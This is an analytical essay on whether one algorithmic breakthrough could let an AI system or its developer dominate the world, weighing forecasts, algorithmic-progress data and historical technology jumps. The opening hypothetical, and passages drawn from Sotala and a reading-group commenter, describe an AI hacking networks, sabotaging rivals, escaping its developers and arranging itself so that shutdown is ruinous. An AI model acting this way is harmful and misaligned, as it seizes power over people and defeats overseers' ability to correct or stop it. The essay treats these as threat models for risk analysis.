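# How a Single Breakthrough in One Domain Could Let an AI System Dominate

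## The scenario, its steps and where the idea came from

For several decades, researchers have discussed whether one AI system, or the company or state that owns it, could become powerful enough to dominate the world. In one scenario, a single breakthrough idea puts an AI system far ahead in one field, such as cyber operations, biology, persuasion or AI research. Its owner, or the system itself, then extends that advantage until nobody can resist.

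Suppose a company of two hundred people discovers a training method that makes its AI system better than any person or rival machine at finding and exploiting software flaws, and keeps the method secret. Within a few weeks the system can get into almost any computer network. The company uses it to read competitors' research, sabotage their training runs and take computing power from data centres without the owners noticing. With the stolen research and extra computing power, the company makes the system good at other things, such as trading and weapons design. A competitor discovers the same method eighteen months later, but this is too late because the company can now cut off that competitor's electricity. It also shuts down the communications of governments that object. In another version, the company loses control of the system in the second month, and the system does all of this for its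 own ends.

### The four steps

The story breaks into four steps:

1. An idea causes a jump in what an AI system can do in some domain.
2. The lead lasts long enough for somebody to use it.
3. The advantage reaches other domains.
4. Somebody turns the advantage into power over people who would rather resist.

The breakthrough has to be an insight, meaning a new understanding of how to do something, rather than more money, data, computing power or labour. A domain is any field of activity in which one can compare ability. The lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present ability.

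The scenario ends in domination only if every step happens. Without the jump, the company is only the best of several competitors. If its lead lasts only a month, rivals have the same tool before anyone has done much with it. If its advantage stays in one domain, the company remains vulnerable in all the others. For example, a firm that can break into any network still has no soldiers, and the police can still raid its offices. Extraordinary abilities don't by themselves lead to domination either, since many organisations that have them still pay taxes and obey the courts.

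So the whole scenario can be no more probable than its least probable step. Written out, with the bar meaning "given that":

P(domination by this route) = P(jump) × P(lead | jump) × P(spread | jump, lead) × P(power | jump, lead, spread)

It is tempting to guess a number for each step separately and multiply. Four guesses of 50% would give about 6%. But that sum is right only if the steps are independent, and they are not. At the other extreme, where whatever makes the jump happen also guarantees everything after it, the answer is 50%. (Both figures are illustrations, not estimates.)

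Some steps make others easier for the leader. A very large jump lets its owner do in a week what would take a year after a modest one, so a short lead is enough. The leader can also use its power to lengthen its lead. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), imagines Google taking strategic advice from an AI whose hard-to-understand code quietly sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the dominant world power.

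Other steps in the scenario work against the leader. Secrecy protects the lead but costs money and limits scale. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in a guest note to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is more useful when used at a larger scale. But open use alerts everyone else, and Bostrom expected that large powers that saw such a technology coming might want to monitor the project or take it over.

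Critics have long complained that arguments for AI risk depend on a series of events all going wrong. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) that many separate routes lead to disaster, and any one of them is enough. That is a fair reply for AI risk in general, but it does less for the single-breakthrough scenario, which is just one route and requires all four steps. It helps only within individual steps, since a jump in any of several domains might be enough for the first step.

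### Two kinds of insight, two kinds of winner

In one version of the scenario, the insight concerns how people build AI. The clearest case is Sotala's "hardware overhang". In it, computers have more raw power than a human brain, but nobody knows how to use that power well. Then somebody writes an algorithm for general intelligence that does, and existing hardware can suddenly run thousands or millions of AIs, by Sotala's estimate, possibly thinking much faster than people. The jump in ability and its spread to other domains are nearly the same event, because a better general learner is better at whatever it studies. This version therefore depends mainly on the first step, which requires that such a powerful idea exists.

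In the other version, the insight lets the AI master a single field of application. A reader commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), from the same reading group, wrote that an AI would need only to optimise very well in one area critical to civilisation, such as warfare or financial trading, and to outwit the people who tried to stop it. The commenter imagined a trading system that arranges its investments so that shutting it down would ruin powerful institutions and leaving it running would enrich them.

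In this version the original idea can be much less powerful, but the later steps have to accomplish much more. The commenter's second condition is also much broader than it looks, because outwitting regulators, courts and armies takes some grasp of politics and law. A narrow trading system would not have that unless somebody had built it in or human owners supplied it.

The obstacles depend on whether the AI is acting for itself or being used by a developer or state. An AI acting for itself first has to get free of its developers or gain power over them. It might escape, or they might release it, for profit or because they are confident it is safe. Sotala also describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation but has never been wrong, so nobody will risk their job by ignoring it. A developer or state using an AI starts with advantages that an AI acting for itself lacks, including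 legal standing, staff and perhaps an army. Its difficulty is staying united, because anyone who controls the system, even an engineer who has planted a backdoor, could turn it on the rest of the organisation.

Ability can lead to domination only if a single agent directs it, so there may also be no winner. Grace points out that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties around the world control different copies.

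### What counts as domination

Bostrom calls the end state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to permit complete world domination. He distinguished having this advantage from using it to form a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the major problems of global coordination. The United States may have had a decisive strategic advantage in 1946, but it did not form a singleton. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought an AI with such an advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to form one.

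Sotala considered decisive strategic advantage too high a bar for assessing danger. An AI that destroyed itself and most of civilisation would never have held such an advantage, because it would not have survived to dominate anyone. He therefore added major strategic advantage, which he defined as a superiority "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophe here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale and at least ten million deaths. Another reason for the lower bar was that, if several AI systems exist, each may do better to try to seize control early, despite poor odds, than to wait while another prepares. A failed attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

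The two terms differ greatly. Sotala remarks that anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. By his definition, then, several heads of government already hold a major strategic advantage, but none of them rules the world, because that takes more than the ability to do enormous harm.

A crucial capability is an ability in one domain that is dangerous by itself, even if the AI isn't superior in other domains. Sotala's examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he stresses that how much ability is dangerous depends on the defences against it. Bostrom had argued that an AI could become superintelligent, and that superintelligence would let it take over the world. Sotala noticed that superintelligence matters in this argument only because it is assumed to include the abilities a takeover requires.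 An AI with only those abilities would be just as capable of taking over. It might be bad at poetry or physics, so people watching for superintelligence might miss it.

The same point answers the common objection that intelligence has many dimensions, so nothing can be superintelligent in all of them. An AI system would need only the abilities that a takeover requires. But this is true almost by definition, and it doesn't establish how many abilities those are. One breakthrough might supply them if two or three are enough, but if taking over the world requires nearly everything people can do, counting only the required abilities excludes very little.

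Two further terms describe the pace of change. A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress that would have taken many years at the earlier rate. Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest ability to AI far beyond human ability. Grace reports that Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Writers also call a takeoff local when one project advances much faster than the rest, and distributed when many advance together. Either a discontinuity or a takeoff can happen without the other. A takeoff could be smooth and still be over within a year, and a discontinuity in cyber operations need not set off a takeoff.

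### From Good to Byrnes

The oldest part of the scenario comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in Gizmodo). His argument is about machines surpassing people and does not depend on one project getting ahead of the others or on a single decisive breakthrough, although Good thought the designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought.

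Competition between projects became a prominent topic in 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could rapidly overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, and Hanson disagreed. Their exchange became known as the Foom Debate, after "foom," slang for a very sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which starts from Good's paragraph and has a section on local versus distributed explosions.

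Bostrom's book of 2014 put the matter into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The formula is more a definition than a discovery, but it separates two things that can make a takeoff fast. AI systems that do AI research increase optimization power, and if each gain speeds up the next, the process is recursive self-improvement. A single insight lowers recalcitrance. Bostrom found the recalcitrance of AI algorithms hard to judge. As Grace summarises him, he thought it could be very low if one last key insight arrived when much else was ready, and that a small team might then be able to complete the remaining work. He did not say that he expected this to happen.

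In a guest note, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. Diego Caleiro, another member of Grace's reading group, replied that the team could instead target one small but decisive part of the economy, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere: "If the pond is chosen correctly, the fish needn't be that big." Christiano conceded that if one kind of resource, such as AI research capacity, abruptly came to matter far more than all the others, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He did not think this very likely either, and he thought the shift would have to come as a surprise. The exchange contains most of the narrow version of the scenario, four years before Sotala introduced terms for it.

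Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, recently revived the idea. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. He expects AI based on this algorithm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, with or without recursive self-improvement. He sees no good way to stop the resulting AI from having a decisive strategic advantage.

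### Who expects the first developer to dominate

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' published statements into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine believe that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise everyone else's defences with few resources. The clearest example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the author of *Situational Awareness*. Those who hold the extinction doctrine, most plainly Yudkowsky, agree that superintelligence will be that powerful but expect its developer to lose control of it and the AI itself to win. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of human work but the order of separate states survives. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has long been sceptical of the dangers of superintelligence, is in this camp.

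Many people fit under more than one of the survey's three headings. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appears under all three, for his remarks on the race with China, for putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and for an essay on a prosperous future in which AI does most of the work. The survey draws on what prominent people have written and said, not on a poll, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. It was written by staff at Conjecture, an AI company, and ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence.

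Belief in dominance also doesn't imply belief in a single breakthrough. In the dominance doctrine as Amadori and colleagues describe it, the leader wins because AI systems take over AI research, after which even a small lead keeps growing, and because the same systems then design and run new weapons. This doesn't require any single new idea. Byrnes does rely on one, and he knows that few people share his view. He guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see today's language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence.

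Others doubt that a takeover is the right thing to watch for. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an overt takeover by something like an uncontrollable superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller, connected disruptions wear society down until it crosses a critical threshold. The accumulative kind could happen without a breakthrough and without anyone gaining a lead.

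## How much one idea can add to what an AI system can do

In Bostrom's formula, a system's rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, so a sudden jump can come either from far more effort or from an idea that makes the system much easier to improve. Suppose 10 units of effort and a recalcitrance of 10 improve the system by 1 unit a year. If the project hires ten times as many researchers and buys ten times as many chips, the rate rises to 10. An insight that cuts recalcitrance from 10 to 1 has the same effect without extra staff or chips. Rivals may not notice such an insight, though they will probably notice a tenfold rise in spending.

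People who expect a fast takeoff disagree about whether the cause will be rapidly growing effort or low recalcitrance, meaning that AI is easy to improve. In the more common view, as Byrnes describes it, improving AI is hard and getting harder, but the effort that goes into it grows even faster. Byrnes instead expects a new kind of AI with low recalcitrance, which would make takeoff sharp even if nobody worked any harder.

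### Byrnes's case for one very large idea

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes starts from the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes regards the whole cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts in a random state and is the main source of human intelligence. Readers who doubt this can apply the argument to the entire brain, since its design has to fit into a rather small genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, although their ancestors evolved for life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that someone will eventually find it.

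Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would need only about one gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, both to run and to learn everything from scratch. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute that companies were using for language models in 2022. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². He doesn't defend this guess in the essay, and says it rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

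He then estimates that 0 to 30 person-years of research lie between the point where the new method seems irrelevant and superintelligence. By his account, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His estimate is low mainly because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple. He adds that language models became useful early by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it could do valuable work that language models couldn't, it would already have nearly all the parts it needed. Its developers could then add neurons, speed it up, or run many copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers.

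Byrnes allows at most two years for this stretch. He thinks one training run would last a couple of weeks, so a single run might even take the system from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence. The resulting system wouldn't know everything, but if asked about an unfamiliar subject such as cryptocurrency, it would spend a day reading and experimenting and then understand it better than any human expert. He estimates, without much confidence, that somebody will find the method in "probably 5 to 25 years".

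The later steps of the argument have weaker evidence. The brain proves that a learning algorithm with these abilities can exist and run on about 20 watts, but not that the algorithm is simple. One commenter on the essay pointed out that the genome has ample room for twenty separate innovations, each hard to discover, in which case a team might find a few, build something impressive and then need years for the rest. The gaming GPU and the 30 person-years are guesses, since nobody has seen the algorithm.

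### Humans and chimpanzees

Byrnes also notes that not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans have built rockets. If a small change to a brain can make that much difference, perhaps a small change to an AI system can too.

Christiano's long-standing answer to this comparison is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so their poor performance tells us little about how good a slightly simpler brain could have been at these things. AI developers do try to make each system useful, so they would be less likely to leave such a large gain untouched until the last moment.

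The timing also weakens the comparison. People with modern brains lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. Much of the gap between what chimpanzees can do and what people can do today came from knowledge that people accumulated and passed on, and a better learning algorithm would not supply all of that knowledge at once. But an AI system can start by reading what people have written, and Byrnes expects it to learn far faster than people did.

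The commenter who suggested twenty separate innovations also argued that partial versions of the brain's algorithm should be useful, because evolution works by small steps and each step has to provide some benefit. But engineers who copy a finished design needn't follow the order in which it evolved, so their partial copies may not work. A copy of a steam engine, for example, may not run until the last piece is in place.

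### Why nobody has found it yet

Ideas with great commercial value rarely go unused for long, because many people are looking for them. Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and concedes most of it. His counterexamples are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that has long carried a $1 million prize and may have a short, elegant proof that is hard to find.

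Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a good idea for decades, but no large industry of researchers was searching for that idea. The mathematical example is a closer comparison, because able people have tried hard and failed. Byrnes says the same of the cortex, which researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand without success. That record fits his estimate of 30 person-years only if nearly all the difficulty comes before anyone sees impressive results.

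The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects developers to have a weak version of the new method before they have a good one. They would combine it with language models and run it on enormous clusters of chips, so the gains would add to the existing trend and perhaps speed it up. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with far more compute would train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He added that a method with a simple core can still be slow to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research.

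Byrnes replied that an unfinished version would only do things that language models can already do, so nobody would notice it or gain much from it. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether an unfinished version would be useful. Greenblatt thinks it would be, even if the first version needed 1,000 times as much compute as the brain to match a top expert.

Greenblatt saw perhaps a 10% chance of a sudden gain worth at least two years of overall progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equated two years of progress with a roughly 400-fold rise in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. He gave about a 3% chance to an outcome much closer to Byrnes's scenario. In that outcome, a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger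 group has built powerful AI. He called these views unsettled.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, wrote mainly for people who think that the need for a new paradigm puts human-level AI far in the future. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's systems, including deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. One form of the rule reproduces his numbers:

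P(at least t more years) = T ÷ (T + t)

Setting the probability to 75% gives t = T ÷ 3. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important idea within three years. Deep learning is sixteen years old by his count, so there is the same chance of an idea as important as that within about five years. These estimates depend on which landmarks are on the list, but they are a rough guide when there is little other evidence.

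Alexander also doubts that a new paradigm would cause a jump. He thinks companies have adopted new paradigms when the old one stopped turning extra compute into better results. He expects this to happen again, with a few months of confusion before progress resumes "from wherever it left off". But he also observes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger models, and the computing power for that now exists. A company that believed in a new idea in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

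### A few deep insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed in their 2008 debate about how much one idea can add to an AI system's ability. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights account for most of what makes a mind powerful, so one team might find the last of them and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected ability to come from a great many small improvements and pieces of knowledge. He thought no team could have enough of these by itself, and each new one would move the leader forward only a little.

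The history of language models offers a partial test of how much one idea can add. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Here, a method is 10 times more efficient than another if it needs a tenth of the training compute to reach the same level of performance.

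Researchers took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to match the original's performance. The components included the method of adjusting the model during training and the way it keeps track of word order. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate results predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times over the pre-2017 baseline, but the actual gain was 7.9 times because the individual gains overlapped.

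So small improvements couldn't explain the 22,000× figure. Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 8× at an easy performance target to 29× at a harder one. Extending the curves gave about 77× at 2017 compute levels and, for an early transformer, 352× at 2023 levels.

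A little algebra shows why the advantage grows. For both designs, the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute C. Call the exponent *a* for the old design and *b* for the new one. Then the gain from switching is

gain(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger, because the new design makes better use of extra compute, the gain keeps rising as companies build larger models.

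The other change whose value depended on scale was a correction of 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, which gave models more training data in relation to their size. It was worth about 3.7×. Here is how the total for 2012 to 2023 breaks down at 2023 compute levels:

| Change | Gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
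| Everything else counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% |

One idea therefore accounts for nearly three-quarters of the reconstructed progress. This supports Yudkowsky's view that ideas differ greatly in value. It gives less support to his view that a small team could race ahead, because the transformer's gain was modest on small computers and became enormous only after companies had spent years and large sums on scaling up. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers gained far more from new algorithms than small ones did, and that a transformative idea could look unremarkable until somebody tested it at great expense.

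The 352× is also an extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and the 2023 figure assumes about 100,000 times more compute than any of the LSTM runs used. Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate of 22,000, calls this kind of extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, but finds the general argument persuasive. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs for large-scale training, so better settings could shrink the gap. The total of 3,360 also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, and many small ideas could account for it.

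Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) relies heavily on these results. He thinks that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer, have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He first estimated a gain of 3 to 5 times, but raised the figure after commenters pointed out techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, many of them from recent Chinese models. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

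Amodei gave a much higher estimate. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×, and guessed that together they come to about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the difficulty of coordinating them lowers the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then get it back to 60%, the company might count this as a 1.5× improvement in algorithms, although they have only kept the new chips from going to waste.

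### How much of the gain comes from ideas

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may actually be better training data. Beren Millidge (2025) argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he presents it as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence. Companies filter out bad text, pay experts to write examples, and have AI systems generate exercises. Some of this takes ingenuity, but a lot of it takes money and labour, which rivals can also supply.

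OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, its 2019 language model. A program called nanochat now produces a model that does equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He offers this as a plausible split and didn't test it.

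Developers behind the frontier can also make progress with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which the small model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute, a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But somebody has to build the large model first, so distillation can't by itself take anybody past the frontier.

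*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of training compute, methods that everyone shares, and methods particular to one company. Training compute for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, and this mattered far more than shared progress or company secrets. Private methods mattered much more in small, efficient models. So far, companies seem to have reached the frontier mainly by spending more on compute, and no secret idea has helped them as much.

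The scale effect could still produce a jump. The transformer's advantage grew over years because companies had to build the computing power to exploit it. That computing power now exists, so if somebody found an idea that improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, they could apply it at full scale almost immediately. A gain of several hundredfold might then come in one step. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to the future.

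Nobody knows whether such an idea exists. Ho suspects that ideas which bring large gains without more compute are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already. Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the same history. He argues that if a few ideas produced most of the gains and the rest added less than tenfold, developers get close to the limits of a new method quickly, and a better paradigm would mature quickly too. He admits that one case is weak evidence. That case also fits his prediction imperfectly, since he expects the next paradigm to need very little compute, while the transformer needed a great deal to show its advantages.

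### Turning an insight into years

A factor of 10 or 100 means little until one compares it with the ordinary pace of progress. Suppose efficiency normally rises by a factor of r each year. After t years it has risen by r^t. An idea worth a factor g is therefore worth the number of years t for which r^t = g:

t = ln g ÷ ln r

A given idea puts its owner less far ahead in a field that is improving faster. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). If efficiency rises sixfold every year, the same gain equals 1.3 years. A hundredfold gain equals 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one.

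Estimates of r vary widely. The 2024 study behind the 22,000 gave about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many tests into a single scale to compare models that were never given the same tests. Its main method gives 6× a year, with a range of 2× to 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. One way of averaging the data gives 60× a year and another gives 16×. The author expects about 20× over the next year, but would not be surprised by anything from 2× to 200×.

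Ho's own best guess, after looking at all of these, is 10× a year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×. He is uneasy about it because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Better data and the scale effect explain some of the discrepancy, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

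The scale effect also makes r depend on which older design is used as the baseline. Suppose companies had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then kept building larger models without any new ideas. Efficiency would rise every year relative to LSTMs but stay flat relative to the first transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern with a later design, which improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

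Rivals of a company with a new idea also buy more chips every year, and training compute for notable models has grown by about 4.1× a year. With algorithms improving at 3× a year, effective compute grows by 3 × 4.1, or about 12.3× a year. The last column of the table uses this combined rate. Because growth in chips already accounts for much of the frontier's progress, this column is the better guide to how far one idea would put its owner ahead of the whole field as it advances.

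| Size of the gain | Example | Years at 3× | Years at 6× | Years at 12.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7× | Chinchilla scaling | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 10× | Amodei's rare, very large improvements | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 77× | Transformer at 2017 scale | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 100× | Illustration | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 352× | Transformer at 2023 scale | 5.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 1,000× | Illustration | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

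By this measure, even the transformer, the largest single improvement Gundlach and colleagues found, equaled between two and five years of progress. No recorded improvement in language models comes near the gain needed to make a decade's progress in one step, which is about 59,000× at the slowest rate in the table and about 60 million× at 6× a year.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fit the same pattern. They improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, though they cost much more to run. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of ability and finds strong evidence in three of them that progress sped up, with reasoning models as the cause. One change was therefore enough to speed up progress, but it advanced the best systems by a year or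 two rather than ten.

Gains in single domains can be larger than these averages. Epoch AI also lists an estimate that individual techniques applied after the main training are usually worth 5× to 30×. At 3× a year, one such technique equals 1.5 to 3.1 years of progress. For the narrow version of the single-breakthrough scenario, in which the AI needs to excel in only one domain, such as hacking, the gain in that domain matters more than the average.

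The conversion also assumes that the old method would have reached the same result with enough compute, which is false for some ideas. If Byrnes is right that language models will never do what a human brain does, however large they get, then no factor g describes the value of his missing algorithm. The table can't rule out such an algorithm because it covers only improvements to a kind of AI that already works. The largest known improvement of that kind was worth a few years.

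## How often a single breakthrough broke the trend in past technologies

Large language models have existed for less than a decade, which is too short a time to show how often a very large breakthrough happens. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years searching the much longer records of other technologies for sudden jumps, partly to find out how likely one is in AI.

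Early in the project, Grace (2015) asked whether such jumps usually come from a huge intellectual insight, the discovery of a natural phenomenon, or a large upfront investment. Only an insight or a discovery fits the single-breakthrough scenario.

### How AI Impacts measures a jump

The researchers first pick a metric, such as the height of the tallest building. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they then work out how fast the metric had been improving, usually treating the earlier trend as a straight line or as exponential growth. Finally they calculate how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, and subtract the years that actually passed:

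size of jump = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the previous record

A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. A new material raised the highest such temperature on record from 35 kelvin (−238°C) in 1986 to 93 kelvin (−180°C) in 1987. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020), the record had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years (58 ÷ 0.41). It took one year, which put the record about 140 years ahead of the trend.

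AI Impacts calls a jump large if it exceeds a hundred years and moderate if it is between ten and a hundred. The formula subtracts the time that passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then catches up with its old trend does not count as having jumped. AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to make the jump surprising.

### Ten jumps of more than a century

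*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends (38 in some counts). Ten events caused large, robust jumps in at least one trend. Five more caused moderate, robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet, pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. Another 48 events were also at least ten years ahead of the expected trend, but the trend was too unclear for this to mean much. Grace says much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries.

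The table lists the ten large jumps. Their sizes come mainly from AI Impacts (2015), the project's regularly updated overview. Grace's report does not settle whether jumps tend to come from insights, so the last column is a rough judgement based on the report's descriptions.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 100 | Building far larger |
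| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Building far larger |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Older idea, extended across the ocean |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Older idea, extended across the ocean |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | Building far larger |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Older idea, extended across the ocean |
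| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | New idea, in a very large project |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | New natural phenomenon, with huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 | Older idea, extended across the ocean |
| YBa2Cu3O7 superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | New natural phenomenon |

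Scale alone explains the pyramid, the ship and the gun reasonably well. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel favored building one that large. Its cargo holds never filled, and it lost money for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but hadn't been worth building, since it was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive.

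The telegraphs, the flight and the missile relied on ideas that were already public. Each technology had been improving elsewhere until it could cross the Atlantic, and then it immediately outperformed the existing ways of crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes got faster as their range grew, and by 1919, when one could fly the distance, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

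The missile was an even clearer case. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do it was certain to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump.

An AI system's capabilities could jump in the same way. It might get steadily better at parts of a cyberattack for years, then become far more dangerous when a small improvement lets it complete a whole attack alone. The change would be abrupt, but it wouldn't require a new insight, and competitors who had followed the same trend would have some warning.

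This leaves the bridge, the bomb and the superconductor as the jumps most like the scenario's first step. The bridge's designer relied on an unconfirmed theory that long decks don't need to be so stiff, because their own weight helps to steady them. But there was also an unusually good reason to pay for a long span, since the bridge became the busiest road bridge in the world. Grace isn't sure what made it so much longer than earlier bridges.

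### The bomb and the superconductor

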